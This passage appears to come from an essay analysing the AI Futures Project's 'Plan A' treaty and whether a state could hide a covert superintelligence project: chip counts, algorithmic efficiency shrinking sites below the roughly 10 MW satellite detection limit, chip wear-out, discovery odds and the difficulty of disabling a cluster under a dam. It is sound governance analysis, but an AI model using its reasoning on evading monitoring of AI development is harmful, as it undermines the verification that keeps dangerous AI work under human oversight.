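Kokotajlo has an answer for people who think the true value is low. He told 80,000 Hours that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the open projects could do it in a few months with all of theirs. The formula gives a similar result. With an exponent of 0.5, if a hidden project needed two years with 1.5 million H100e, the open ones would need about three months. Anyone who fears a hidden project should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race.

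This is a good argument for preferring an agreement to no agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement is safe. If research needs few chips, Plan A's margin against cheating is small, and a state that expected this would have a stronger motive to cheat. The comparison also changes once the agreement caps the open projects' abilities, because the hidden project then only has to overtake competitors that have deliberately stopped.

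### Better algorithms, smaller sites

The hidden project would also benefit from everyone else's AI research, which Plan A requires to be public so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. After the scenario's release, one reader argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restrictions on giant data centres would then not be enough.

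The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The group would rather let AI advance through more chips, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects. Another participant thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, which would keep most discoveries inside monitored sites.

Regulators' ability to hold back algorithms is much less certain than their ability to count chips. A critic in the same discussion described an overworked agency that notices a suspicious improvement and takes months to understand it, by which time several companies have copied it. The critic doubted that such a system could slow progress more than twofold. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's creators, had reportedly conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to do most of the slowing and that openness alone would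 not be enough.

Better algorithms, like better chips, make a hidden site harder to detect because it needs less power. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, work that first needed a 260 MW site would need 8 MW five years later on the same chips. Satellites are known to recognise data centres reliably only above about 10 MW. Alexander gives improving algorithms as a reason not to let the agreement run for many decades. Once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, any government or company could be hiding one.

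Another reader proposed going further and destroying chip factories and a large part of the existing chips. Kokotajlo's team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that it would make a covert project of 100,000 chips far more valuable. In Plan A such a project, about the size of the reference cluster, competes with hundreds of millions of H100e and gains its owner little. In a world with almost no other AI chips, it might be the most powerful AI project on Earth. The importance of a hidden cluster therefore depends on how much compute the agreement leaves in the open. If a treaty cuts the open stock to a hundredth, inspectors must be able to find clusters a hundred times smaller to keep the same margin.

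The hidden chips would also wear out. The reader who made this proposal believed that most AI chips fail within about five years. If so, a ten-year project would run out of hardware halfway through unless it had spares or a steady supply of smuggled replacements, and each delivery would risk detection. But five years is a rule of thumb, and operators who ran their chips more gently might keep many of them working longer.

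The AI Futures Project calls its modelling of covert projects a current best guess and says its team members had different intuitions about it. It thinks a project the size of the one in the story would very likely be detected, but it is less sure of this than of its other argument, that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring technology would let both sides rule out a hidden project. It gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

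### Whether detection would come soon enough

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, has asked whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. For a hidden cluster, that depends on how long the cluster takes to build and how long the project takes after the computers start.

One participant in the discussion of Plan A guessed that spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. The guess was for a world that had destroyed its chip factories, and it had no time limit. For example, if the chance is 70% over ten years and the risk is the same each year, the chance in any one year is about 11%. The example also assumes that the rival needs a year after the discovery to confirm it, decide what to do and act.

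| Time the hidden project needs | Chance of discovery by then | Chance of discovery a year or more before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% | 66% |
| 2 years | 21% | 11% |

The year's delay hardly matters if the project needs a decade, but it halves the chance of catching the project in time if it needs only two years. Plan A's case for safety therefore depends far more on research being slow with few chips than on satellites or electricity records. If research were fast, a rival would have to detect the site during construction, which might take only three months if power and cooling were already in place.

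After finding the site, the rival would still have to shut it down. Plan A's main penalty, the destruction of data centres built after the agreement, would not affect a cluster under a mountain. Kokotajlo intends this penalty to return both countries to roughly where they stood before the deal, when the hidden project had 0.25 per cent of the world's chips. The rival could attack the site, but a hydroelectric station is an unusually bad target. Breaking the dam could drown thousands of people downstream, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined and the United States has not, forbids attacks on dams that would cause such losses, even when the dam is a military objective. Cutting the lines to the grid would not stop a cluster that takes its power straight from the generators. An attacker would have to disable the generators or the cooling pipes inside the rock,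 probably by sabotage, and would need to know much more about the site than its location.
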